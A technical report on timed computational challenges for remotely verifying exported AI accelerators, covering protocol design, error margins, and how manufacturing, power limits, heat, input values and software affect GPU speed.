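# Timing margins between genuine AI accelerators and the fastest plausible impostor

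## Timed challenges and the margin they need

A timed challenge tests whether a particular chip is present and working. A verifier sends the chip a new, unpredictable computation and accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives within a time limit. Timed challenges matter to governments that restrict the export of AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. A regulator that has licensed ten thousand of them for a data centre abroad would like to check that they are still there without sending an inspector every month.

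The test works only if nearly all genuine chips finish before the time limit and the fastest impostor does not. Genuine chips are working chips of the registered model, and an impostor is any other hardware that an adversary could plausibly put in their place.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Most proposals for checking a chip's location remotely rely on signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a message (a "ping") and the chip replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Using several servers narrows down the chip's position. In *Tracking AI Chips*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared this method with inventory tools, video inspections and several others. They favoured a centralised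 ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They thought the cost looked feasible but not trivial, and that the shortcomings of location checks were significant and had received too little attention.

The US Chip Security Act would require some such check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chips have been diverted. Pings and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and the department would choose which to require.

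The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not comment. But at the end of November, it began requiring cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location partly from communication delay.

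The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), dated 9 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House might vote that same week. The Act is not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the March text.

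A ping by itself shows only that something answered from nearby. A cryptographic key stored in the registered chip ties the answer to that chip, but someone who copied the key could answer from other hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing the key with a fingerprint, a pattern of small manufacturing differences that a program can read. Across 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program matched 98.8% of single runs and every pair of runs to the right chip. Nobody has yet shown that such fingerprints stay stable over years and across temperatures, or that they stay distinct in a large fleet.

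A timed challenge tests only for raw speed, which an impostor cannot gain by copying a key. It is not designed to distinguish one H200 from another.

### From the seed to the verdict

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that serves well as a template, though its purpose was to infer how busy a GPU is. The paper presents its timings as heuristic indicators, not as proof against a determined adversary.

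The verifier draws a random number, the seed, from a physical source of randomness, then starts a timer and sends the seed to the chip. The chip expands the seed into two large matrices by a fixed rule, so a message of a few bytes sets a task on gigabytes of data. Each seed must be new, or an adversary could replay a recorded answer. It must also be unpredictable, and Tee and Happel add that this requires more possible seeds than anyone could work through in advance. The verifier can compute the right answer to any seed, so a timed challenge doesn't need the list of seeds and responses, recorded at registration, that their fingerprints rely on.

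The next step is the computation, for which Monfared and colleagues use tasks including general matrix multiplication (GEMM), the operation that dominates AI computing. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations, half multiplications and half additions, so the verifier knows in advance how much work it has asked for.

The chip then returns a hash, a short digest that changes if any bit of the result changes. Sending the result itself would distort the timing. A 40,000 by 40,000 matrix with two-byte entries is 3.2 gigabytes, which takes more than two and a half seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

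To check correctness, the verifier can repeat the computation on a chip it trusts and compare hashes. This works only if both chips round every number identically, down to the last bit. A verifier who has the full matrix can instead test random linear combinations of its rows and columns, which Monfared and colleagues mention and which takes less computation. In the simplest form, to check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. That takes about 6n² operations, which for n = 40,000 is some 13,000 times fewer than the multiplication. The verifier can also combine the two checks. The responder sends the hash within the time limit, which commits it to one result, and sends the matrix later. The verifier picks r only after the hash arrives.

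The verifier checks the time last. In the protocol of Monfared and colleagues, it subtracts a fixed allowance for the network from each round's time, averages over many rounds, and accepts if the average is no longer than a threshold. A round with a wrong answer drops out of the average, so an impostor could deliberately answer wrongly whenever it was running late, and only its faster rounds would count. To use the protocol against impostors, the verifier would need to treat a wrong or missing answer as a failure.

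Distance needs its own short ping, because the long computation can measure only the speed of the hardware. Tee and Happel note that the response time is the sum of signal travel and computation, and warn that an adversary who computes faster than expected, by overclocking for instance, can use the time saved to be farther away. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond saved allows up to 150 kilometres of extra distance, out and back. Saving one per cent of a ten-second computation allows up to 15,000 kilometres.

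### Why the test is one-sided

If a challenge contains W operations and a correct answer arrives after at most L seconds of computing, the responding hardware sustained at least W/L operations per second, provided that nobody has found a shortcut through the computation. An accepted answer establishes only this lower bound. Monfared and colleagues build the same limit into their decision rule, which tests the hypothesis that the rate of work is at or above a minimum.

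A faster chip can finish early and wait before answering. Rejecting answers that come too soon would not help, because the impostor can time its answer to fall in the middle of the normal range. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so no time limit will stop a Blackwell chip from passing as an H200.

An adversary who leaves a faster chip behind to take a slower one usually loses by the exchange. The exchange becomes worthwhile if one fast chip can answer challenges for several slower ones in turn, which is a reason to challenge all the chips at a site at the same time.

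A genuine chip may answer late because it is hot, it is busy with a customer's job, or the network is slow, so failing the test does not prove substitution. A late answer is the kind of lead that CSET would hand to physical inspectors.

### What sets the speed of a chip

A GPU consists largely of many copies of one block, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. A large accelerator has on the order of a hundred, all paced by a clock signal that ticks more than a billion times a second. Each block contains matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that multiply small matrices in a few ticks. These units matter most here because general matrix multiplication (GEMM) accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, according to figures that Monfared and colleagues cite.

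The chip keeps the data in its main memory, separate from the arithmetic circuits. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from this memory. The power limit is the most power the whole chip may draw. When a heavy computation reaches that limit or a temperature limit, the chip lowers its clock speed, which is called throttling.

For a computation that keeps the matrix units busy, these parts give a simple estimate:

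time = operations / (units × operations per clock × clock × efficiency)

"Units" means the number of streaming multiprocessors, "operations per clock" is the number of operations the matrix units in each one complete per tick, and "efficiency" is the share of the theoretical peak that real software reaches. A hypothetical chip has 100 units, 4,000 operations per clock in each, a clock of 1.5 billion ticks per second and an efficiency of 0.7. Its peak is 600 trillion operations per second, of which it achieves 420 trillion. Multiplying two 40,000-by-40,000 matrices needs 128 trillion operations and takes 0.3 seconds, so a sequence of 33 multiplications takes about ten seconds. If the clock slows by five per cent, the sequence takes 10.6 seconds.

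The estimate holds only if moving the data takes less time than the arithmetic. Reading two of those matrices and writing a third moves at least 9.6 gigabytes, which takes about 3 milliseconds at a hypothetical bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second, or about a hundredth of the arithmetic time. In a task with little arithmetic per byte, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, and the total time is close to the bytes moved divided by the bandwidth.

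A chip's design fixes two of the four factors in the denominator, the number of units and the operations per clock, so a verifier can look them up for both the genuine chip and a suspected impostor. The other two, clock speed and efficiency, are less certain because they depend on the individual chip, its cooling, its power limit and the software. For these, a careful verifier assumes pessimistic values for the genuine chip and optimistic ones for the impostor.

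### False rejections, false acceptances and the margin

Times vary from chip to chip and from run to run, so any time limit can fail a genuine chip (a false rejection) or pass an impostor (a false acceptance). A longer limit makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common.

Let *a* be the share of false rejections that the verifier will tolerate, and T_gen(1−a) the time within which the remaining share, 1−a, of genuine tests finish. Let *b* be the tolerable probability of a false acceptance, and T_imp(b) the time that the fastest plausible impostor beats with probability *b* only. The margin is the ratio of the two:

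margin = T_imp(b) / T_gen(1−a)

Above 1, a range of time limits keeps both kinds of error within tolerance. Below 1, no limit does, so the verifier has to accept more of one kind or the other.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose genuine times follow a bell curve with a mean of 10.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and *a* and *b* are both one in a thousand. Then T_gen(1−a) is 10.62 seconds. Two impostors, whose times also follow bell curves, compare with it as follows.

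| | Mean time | Standard deviation | T_imp(b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor A | 10.8 s | 0.2 s | 10.18 s | 0.96 |
| Impostor B | 13.0 s | 0.3 s | 12.07 s | 1.14 |

The timing distributions of genuine chips and impostor A overlap. A limit of 10.62 seconds, which nearly all genuine chips meet, lets A pass about 18% of tests. A limit of 10.18 seconds excludes A but fails genuine chips in 18% of tests. At 10.4 seconds, halfway between these limits, both error rates are about 2%, more than twenty times the tolerance. Against impostor B, any limit from 10.62 to 12.07 seconds works.

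The margin is smaller than the difference in average speed. Impostor B takes 30% longer than a genuine chip on average, but the margin is only 14% because genuine chips sometimes run slower than average and the impostor sometimes runs faster. Impostor A is 8% slower on average, and there is no margin.

The genuine distribution has to cover the whole fleet, including a mediocre chip in the warmest rack. The adversary needs only one good impostor, and can pick the best of many specimens, cool it well and tune its software for this single task. T_imp(b) is therefore always partly an estimate of what a capable adversary could achieve, whereas T_gen(1−a) can be measured directly by timing many chips of one model under conditions like those of the test.

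## Speed differences among chips of the same model

Chips of the same model do the same amount of arithmetic per clock tick but do not all hold the same clock speed. In large fleets, the time for an identical matrix multiplication typically varies by several per cent from chip to chip, and a few chips are much slower than the rest. How short the time limit can be depends on these slow chips, so a verifier has to know how slow they are and how many there are.

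### Manufacturing variation and binning

Speed differences among chips of the same model begin during manufacturing. Derek Jones, on the blog The Shape of Code, points out that some connections in a modern processor may be only a dozen or so atoms wide. A difference of one atom changes how quickly the processor heats up, and a hot processor lowers its clock speed, although the number of instructions it executes per clock cycle stays the same. Two processors with the same power budget can therefore run at different speeds.

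*ClusterBench* (2026), a paper on benchmarking computer clusters, names two properties that vary between dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. One is the clock speed that a die can reach. The other is its leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching. Leakage does no useful work, but it counts towards the power limit. To a first approximation:

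power = leakage power + k × voltage² × clock

The factor k depends on the circuit and the computation. A die with slow transistors needs a higher voltage to reach a given clock speed, so it uses more power at that speed. A die that leaks more current has less power left for switching.

Suppose a hypothetical chip has a 700-watt limit, and one die leaks 70 watts while another leaks 120. That leaves them 630 and 580 watts for switching. Over much of the working range, voltage must rise roughly in proportion to clock speed, so switching power grows with about the cube of clock speed. The cube root of 580/630 is 0.973, so the leakier die runs at a clock speed about 2.7% lower. If arithmetic takes up nearly all of the computing time, that die takes about 2.8% longer to do the same work.

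Makers remove some of this variation by binning, which means testing finished dies and selling them as different models or grades according to quality. If a die has a few defective blocks, the maker can switch them off and still sell it. The full H100 die has 144 streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia enables 132 of them in the SXM version, which sits on a server board, and 114 in the PCIe version, a plug-in card.

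Within one version, every chip has the same number of units. Binning by speed allows more variation, because a die qualifies for a grade by meeting a minimum speed, and one that comfortably exceeds it may go into the same grade. Narrower grades would make the chips more alike, but the maker would have fewer dies to sell in each.

### Measurements in controlled fleets

In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues tested more than 90% of the GPUs in each of five US computing clusters. The largest was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, a model two generations older than the H100. Every GPU in a cluster multiplied the same two matrices, each roughly 25,000 by 25,000, 100 times per run. The researchers repeated the runs over days or weeks and took medians so that a single bad run would not distort a chip's result. Within a cluster, times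 varied by 7 to 9%, and outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU.

The spread depended heavily on the program. On Longhorn, a cluster of 416 V100s in Texas, it was 9% for matrix multiplication but only about 1% for PageRank, a program that analyses networks and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The spread was 22% for training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, with the worst case 3.5 times slower than the median. However, that job ran on several GPUs at once, and one slow GPU can delay the others, so the 22% does not measure the variation between single chips.

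*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) attributes the larger spread in arithmetic-heavy programs to power management. These programs push a chip against its power limit, where differences in silicon affect clock speed. A program that mostly waits for memory stays below that limit. The paper adds that variability is getting worse as transistors shrink, so the V100 results may understate the spread among newer chips.

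Measurements from Longhorn also provide some evidence about the cause. Its GPUs were allowed to run at 1,530 megahertz (MHz, millions of ticks per second), but they ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz during the multiplication. GPUs with slower clocks took longer, with a correlation of −0.97 between clock speed and run time. The correlation between temperature and run time was only 0.46, and GPUs at the same temperature differed in run time by as much as 10%. A warm position in the rack could therefore explain some of the slow chips, but not most of the spread.

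For newer models, the largest measurements come from Meta. To predict how lagging GPUs affect the length of a training run, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (*PRISM*, 2025) timed several GEMM tasks on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's production clusters of V100s, A100s, H100s and H200s. They ran each task on 2,944 to 6,808 GPUs and took its median time on each GPU. Those medians varied across GPUs by 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the task.

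They then picked a GPU of median speed and ran the same multiplication on it 1,000 times. Its times varied by 0.98 to 6.46%, again depending on the task. A single chip's times in a controlled setting can therefore vary nearly half as much as times varied between chips in the comparison with the largest spread.

The paper does not define "variation", and its clock readings suggest that the 14% may leave out the slowest chips. Clocks on the A100s differed by roughly 500 MHz, and a chip running 500 MHz below the A100's maximum of 1,410 MHz would need about 55% more time for the same arithmetic. Alternatively, the 500 MHz may include differences between tasks as well as between chips.

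A revised version of the paper adds clock readings from 286,212 H100s running at 100% utilisation. Their mean clocks ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. If clock speed were the only difference, the slowest would take 2.1 times as long as the fastest to do the same computation. This ratio overstates the difference between chips, because utilisation usually measures only whether a program is running, and a heavy program lowers the clock more than a light one. The range probably reflects differences in jobs, power settings and cooling as well as in the chips themselves.

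Golden and colleagues chose 1,200 MHz to represent a degraded GPU. At that speed, a chip would need 1.65 times as long as one at 1,980 MHz to do the same work. The researchers do not state how many of the H100s ran that slowly. That count matters more to a verifier than either end of the range, because if the tolerance for false rejections is one in a thousand, 286 such chips in the whole fleet would reach that limit.

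Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, measured language models instead of bare multiplications. They ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on 128 Nvidia L40s, a cheaper data-centre GPU, spread over 16 servers. The fastest L40 produced 10.8% more text per second than the average and the slowest 13.2% less, so the fastest was 27.7% faster than the slowest. The slowest took about 15% longer than an average chip to produce the same amount of text.

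The researchers also compared chips from three makers by the time each chip took to generate a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Amazon's Trainium had the narrowest spread, 1.44%, and the L40 the widest, 15.86%, with AMD's MI300X in between. These spreads aren't directly comparable, because each platform ran a different language model and Trainium handled 32 requests at a time, against 128 on the other two. Trainium's lighter load may explain some of its narrower spread, since on a single server of L40s the gap between the fastest and slowest chip widened as the number of simultaneous requests rose, which the researchers attributed to higher power draw.

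### Rented GPUs

Customers who rent GPUs from cloud companies get a more mixed set of chips than Meta and the national laboratories, which run their own machines. In 2026, researchers from the university William & Mary, the Jefferson Lab (a US physics laboratory) and the company Silicon Data tested about 3,500 rented GPUs. Compute performance differed by up to 34.5% among PCIe H100s, and memory bandwidth by up to 38% among H200s. Silicon Data sells benchmarks, so it benefits when customers believe that GPUs of the same model differ.

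Manufacturing variation probably doesn't explain all of the bandwidth figure. The memory-bound program on Longhorn varied by only about 1%, though that was on an older model and excluded outliers. Wawdhane and colleagues list several causes outside the chip: the operating system's scheduling, competition for the link between the GPU and the rest of the server, and the virtualisation software that lets cloud companies divide up their machines. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026), an analysis of an earlier Silicon Data study, similarly argues that the system around the GPU now matters more than the GPU itself.

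In a timed challenge, a verifier can fix the chip's software and power setting and require that it do no other work during the test, although it cannot change the silicon. Genuine chips tested this way should perform more like those in the controlled fleets. Without these conditions, the rented-GPU figures are the safer guide.

### Slow chips tend to stay slow

Much of the speed difference between chips is stable over time. Sinha and colleagues collected matrix-multiplication times for six weeks on Longhorn and eight on Summit, and found consistent results across days of the week and times of day. Wawdhane and colleagues found a gap of up to 7.7% between the best and worst GPUs in a server with eight L40s, and the gap persisted for a week. They also tried three loads on an L40 server, and the fastest and slowest GPUs were the same each time.

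It is less clear how long a measured speed remains valid. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* treats profiling a cluster as a one-time task, on the grounds that a GPU's variability is consistent over time. Wawdhane and colleagues warn that their speed profiles often go out of date when cooling or power arrangements change. Both can be right, since a chip's surroundings can change even though the silicon stays much the same. A chip that was slow last week will probably be slow this week in the same slot, but its old measurements are a weaker guide once it has moved to another building. The timing studies cover weeks, whereas a regulator may want to check an exported chip for years.

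Because these speed differences persist, the share of late tests in a fleet can be misleading. If 1% of tests are late, every chip could be late occasionally, or one chip in a hundred could be late every time. Most chips that fail a first test would pass a second in the first case, but almost none would in the second case.

### Which figure a verifier needs

The published spreads run from 1% to nearly 40%, partly because their authors measured different things.

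| Source | Chips | Spread | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Five clusters, mostly V100s | 7–9% | Whisker to whisker, without outliers |
| Golden and colleagues | 2,944–6,808 GPUs per task | 1.64–14.04% | Median times of GPUs; "variation" undefined |
| Wawdhane and colleagues | 128 L40s | 27.7% | Fastest against slowest |
| William & Mary, Jefferson Lab and Silicon Data | About 3,500 rented GPUs | Up to 34.5% (compute), 38% (bandwidth) | Largest differences found |

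The whiskers in the first row are those of a standard box plot. Sinha and colleagues take the range of run times covered by the middle half of the GPUs and extend it on each side by one and a half times its width. They define variation as the width of the extended range divided by the median run time, and they exclude GPUs outside that range as outliers.

The slow tail of run times is much heavier than the middle of the distribution suggests. If run times followed a bell curve, the whiskers would enclose 99.3% of the chips and span 5.4 standard deviations. A variation of 8% would then mean a standard deviation of about 1.5%, and only one chip in a thousand would take more than 4.6% longer than the median. A chip that takes 1.5 times as long as the median lies more than 30 standard deviations out, which would be extremely unlikely under a bell curve. A time limit extrapolated from the middle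 of the distribution would therefore fail more genuine chips than intended.

The gap between the fastest and slowest chips includes outliers, but it grows with the number of chips compared. Wawdhane and colleagues simulated this effect by drawing groups of different sizes from their 128 L40s. The expected gap was 11.9% in a group of four and 23.4% in a group of 64. Sample size may also explain some of the difference between the 14% in Meta's GEMM tests and the twofold range of clocks in its H100 fleet, since the fleet sample was more than 40 times as large.

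The full range also includes the fastest chips, which don't affect false rejections. How much longer a slower chip takes depends on which chip the speed difference is measured against. If the slower chip does 34.5% less work per second than the faster one, it takes 53% longer, but if the faster chip does 34.5% more work per second than the slower one, the slower chip takes only 34.5% longer. A verifier should convert these percentages into time relative to a typical chip before using them.

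Percentiles do not depend on fleet size, but they are useful here only if they reach far enough into the tail. Wawdhane and colleagues mark the 5th and 95th percentiles in their comparison of the three makers' chips. A limit at the 95th percentile would fail 500 chips in a fleet of 10,000.

Estimating the rate of false rejections requires the times of individual tests, including outliers, up to T_gen(1−a), which is the 99.9th percentile for a tolerance of one in a thousand. Sinha and colleagues and Golden and colleagues used the median time for each chip. Those medians are unsuitable here because a challenge times a single run, and medians hide the variation between runs.

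A longer challenge averages out some of the run-to-run variation, but none of the difference between chips. If the times of 33 successive multiplications varied independently, the relative variation of their total would be 5.7 times (the square root of 33) smaller than that of a single multiplication. The actual reduction is smaller, because a chip that is too hot during one multiplication is likely to be too hot during the next.

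Measuring the slow tail takes a large sample. If 128 chips all finish within some limit, the true share of slower chips could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 0.1%, about 3,000 randomly chosen chips would all have to finish in time. The fleets at Meta and Oak Ridge are large enough for this, but the set of 128 L40s is not.

Some of the worst outliers are defective, and the measurements on Longhorn helped its administrators identify a poorly performing node. But a chip that returns correct answers at two-thirds of the normal speed still counts as genuine, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong. Instead of dropping the outliers, it is better to time every chip at registration and have the operator repair or replace the slowest before the first challenge. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* similarly recommends periodic tests to find underperforming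 GPUs and direct maintenance to them.

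## Power limits, heat, clocks and software

Run times vary partly because conditions change between tests, such as the power limit, the chip's temperature, the numbers in the matrices, the software and other jobs on the chip. These conditions can affect run times more than the differences between chips do. A verifier can hold most of these conditions steady, but only with the operator's help.

### How a chip sets its clock speed

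A chip under heavy load adjusts its clock continuously. Its firmware measures the power draw and the temperature. If either exceeds its limit, the firmware lowers the clock, and with it the voltage, because a slower circuit works at a lower voltage. If both are below their limits, it raises the clock again, up to a fixed maximum. Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. Sinha and colleagues note that Nvidia and AMD have not disclosed the details of their controllers.

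Switching power is proportional to voltage² × clock, so slowing the clock by 10% cuts switching power by 10%. If the voltage also falls by 5%, the total cut is 19%.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, built a model that predicts the clock speed at which a chip settles. A computation that needs C clock ticks takes C/f seconds at clock speed f and uses an amount of energy E(f). When the chip is at its power limit, it settles at the clock speed for which

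E(f) / (C/f) = power limit

The left side is the average power, which always rises with clock speed, so there is only one solution. The run time is therefore the energy divided by the power limit. On a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a limit of 1,000 watts, their program used 0.381 joules to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, so the multiplication takes about 0.38 milliseconds. At the power limit, anything that increases the energy, such as a leaky die or a wasteful program, also increases the run time.

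Liu and colleagues also found that the voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum. A small drop in clock speed near the maximum therefore saves a lot of power, because the voltage falls too. At low speeds, nearly all the saving comes from the slower clock.

### Lower power limits

Operators can set a chip's power limit below the maker's maximum, for example to save electricity. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on H100s and H200s, 16 GPUs at a time, in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. They ran double-precision matrix multiplications at limits from 200 to 700 watts, 50 times on each GPU at each limit. Speed rose steeply from 200 to 400 watts, but between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts added only about 10%.

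At those rates, a chip limited to 500 watts takes about 21% longer than one limited to 700. If clock speed grew with the cube root of total power, it would take only 12% longer. The slowdown is greater partly because the memory runs at a fixed speed and keeps drawing about 100 to 110 watts on the H100, which leaves less power for arithmetic. The exact figures will differ at the lower precision that AI mostly uses.

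A 21% slowdown is enough to eliminate a modest margin. Impostor B in the earlier example had a margin of 1.14 against chips at full power. If the genuine chips took 21% longer, the margin would be 0.94. A verifier should therefore require the full power limit during the test.

Memory speed depends less on the power limit, at least on the H100, which kept its full bandwidth even at 200 watts. The H200's faster memory needs more power, and it lost bandwidth at limits of 300 watts and below. With the limit set to 200 watts, the H200 drew about 250 watts during memory-heavy work, so even an honestly reported limit does not always match the real power draw.

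A low power limit also makes chips differ more in speed. Sinha and colleagues used administrator rights on CloudLab, a small research cluster, to vary the power limit of 12 V100s between 100 and 300 watts. Matrix-multiplication times varied across the chips by 9% at 300 watts and by 18% at 150 watts, with more outliers at low limits. GPU makers told the researchers that their controllers may be less well tuned for very low power.

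Leakage is another possible explanation. The two hypothetical dies that leaked 70 and 120 watts differed in clock speed by 2.7% at a 700-watt limit. At 350 watts, they would have 280 and 230 watts left for switching. If the voltage could not fall any further, clock speed would be proportional to that remainder, and the leakier die would run 18% slower. The real difference would be smaller, because leakage also falls with voltage.

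### Pinned clocks

An administrator can pin the clock speed to a fixed value instead of letting the controller choose it. Sinha and colleagues tried this on the same 12 V100s, and the variation between chips changed little. They do not give the pinned speed, but a likely explanation is that a chip at its power limit slows down regardless of the speed the administrator requested. The V100s on Longhorn, for example, never held their maximum clock speed during matrix multiplication, so pinning them at that speed would have changed nothing.

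*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) describes a way to find a clock speed that a chip can hold. Its tool warms the chip up for one second, runs matrix multiplications for about 1.5 seconds, and pins the clock to the median speed observed. Without this step, clock speeds typically varied by 5 to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart.

This method makes each chip more consistent, but the chips still differ from one another because each gets a different clock speed. Pinning every chip to a speed that the slowest can hold would remove most of those differences. But it would do little to widen the margin, because the slowest chips determine the time limit and would be no faster than before.

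### Heat

Heat slows a chip because leakage grows with temperature, which leaves less power for switching. Above a set temperature, the firmware lowers the clock further. The V100s on Longhorn and Summit slow down at 87 °C and shut down at 90 °C, although none got that hot in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. Chip temperatures varied less in clusters cooled by water or mineral oil than in air-cooled ones, but chip speeds varied just as much.

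Better cooling therefore does not remove the differences in silicon, but poor cooling can have a much larger effect than they do. Golden and colleagues recorded why clocks changed during repeated multiplications in Meta's fleet, and temperature limits accounted for 76% of the changes.

*Cloud GPUs Throttled to 25% Due to Poor Cooling*, a post by a blogger called matt, documents a severe case on a rented H100 with a 350-watt limit. Training steps that had taken 0.7 seconds took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds an hour later. The GPU was at 88 °C, and its clock had fallen from 1,755 MHz to between 450 and 550 MHz. The blogger then let the GPU go idle, restarted the training and recorded the GPU's state 100 times a second. It ran at full speed for only the first ten seconds. Within a minute its clock had dropped as low as 345 MHz, and it then drew 150 to 250 watts.

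Although this H100 was genuine and working, whether it passed a timed challenge would have depended on the challenge's length. Starting from idle, it could have completed a ten-second challenge at full speed, but it would have been throttled for most of a one-minute challenge. Arithmetic takes 3.5 times as long at 500 MHz as at 1,755 MHz.

### Short bursts and sustained runs

Even a well-cooled chip runs faster at first. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 going from idle to full load may draw about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds, instead of its usual 1,000. During that time it ran 13 to 21% faster than later. To measure sustained speed, they let the chip cool to 45 °C, ran it for three seconds and discarded the first second. They repeated this three times and took the median.

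Other start-up effects make the first moments slower. An idle chip may need time to raise its clock. In one session recorded in *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. Caches also start empty, including those that hold recent address translations. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) measured a 43% drift in memory-read times over a series of runs on a single GPU and ruled out clock speed and heat as the cause.

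A challenge that lasts half a second or less can fall almost entirely within the initial boost. An idle chip would then finish in about 12 to 17% less time than one that has just been working. An adversary can keep an impostor cool and idle until the seed arrives, whereas a genuine chip may have come straight from a customer's job. In a ten-second challenge, half a second of boost saves only about 1% of the time. But heat can take much longer to build up, as it did on the blogger's H100, so a cold impostor keeps some advantage even in a ten-second challenge.

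### The numbers in the matrices

The values in the matrices affect speed, even though the chip does the same number of operations. Transistors use power mainly when they switch. Fewer of them switch when successive numbers are alike, so a chip at its power limit can run at a higher clock speed.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, gives matrix multiplication times for a B300, another Blackwell chip. Each test varied the values in one of the two matrices but kept the sizes and number format the same. The grouped task runs eight smaller multiplications in one call.

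| Values in the matrix | One large multiplication | Grouped multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 24.7 ms | 31.1 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 25.8 ms | 31.7 ms |
| Random sign, fixed magnitude | 24.2 ms | 26.0 ms |
| One constant value | 24.4 ms | 20.6 ms |
| All zeros | 19.4 ms | 18.9 ms |

Each figure is the median of only five timed calls in a single session, and nobody recorded the clock speed, so the report does not identify the cause.

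In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, a user reported that a plug-in H100 reached about 400 trillion operations per second on ordinary matrices while running at 1 GHz and drawing its full 350 watts. On matrices of zeros, it ran at 1.75 GHz and exceeded 700 trillion operations per second.

The effect of input values on run time seems to depend on the power limit. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse) found that the choice of values could change a GPU's power draw by almost 40%. As the Olmo-core report notes, the paper's main A100 tests used a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling, and the average run time in those tests stayed the same to the microsecond.

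Differences in input data can easily skew software comparisons. In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024), Horace He reported 258 trillion operations per second with one library and 288 trillion with another. The second library's test program used more predictable numbers, which explained the apparent advantage.

A timed challenge needs random matrices, because the product of constant ones is trivial to compute. On the B300, the large multiplication took 4.5% longer with uniformly distributed random numbers than with normally distributed ones. The arrangement of the entries can affect power draw. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that matrices in which half the entries were zeros drew as much power as fully random ones when the random entries were spread evenly. A verifier should therefore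 set the time limit using matrices generated by the same rule as those in the challenge.

### Software versions and kernels

Software alone can change a chip's speed by more than the spread across the whole fleet. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, trained a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, training throughput rose by 57% with 16-bit numbers and by 34% with 8-bit numbers. Part of the gain came from faster communication between GPUs, so a multiplication on a single chip would have gained less. Improvement also slows as software matures. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024.

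A chip's speed depends heavily on the kernel, the program that carries out the multiplication on the chip. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a B300 multiplying 4-bit numbers reached less than a third of its theoretical peak with one Nvidia library and about half with a particular version of cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix arithmetic.

Custom kernels can be faster than even the best kernel in a standard library. Liu and colleagues tried every matrix-multiplication algorithm in cuBLAS for 60 matrix shapes, then wrote kernels that moved less data and so used less energy. Their kernels were on average 4.9% faster than the best of cuBLAS on the B200 and 6.6% faster on the H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100. On the H100 NVL, they were 17.4% faster than PyTorch's default choice of kernel. An adversary could speed up an impostor's kernels in similar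 ways, so a verifier who times genuine chips with default software loses part of the margin.

Switching kernels can also alter the answer. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) notes that optimisations may change the order in which a chip adds numbers. This can change the rounding, so a correct answer from a different kernel may fail a hash comparison.

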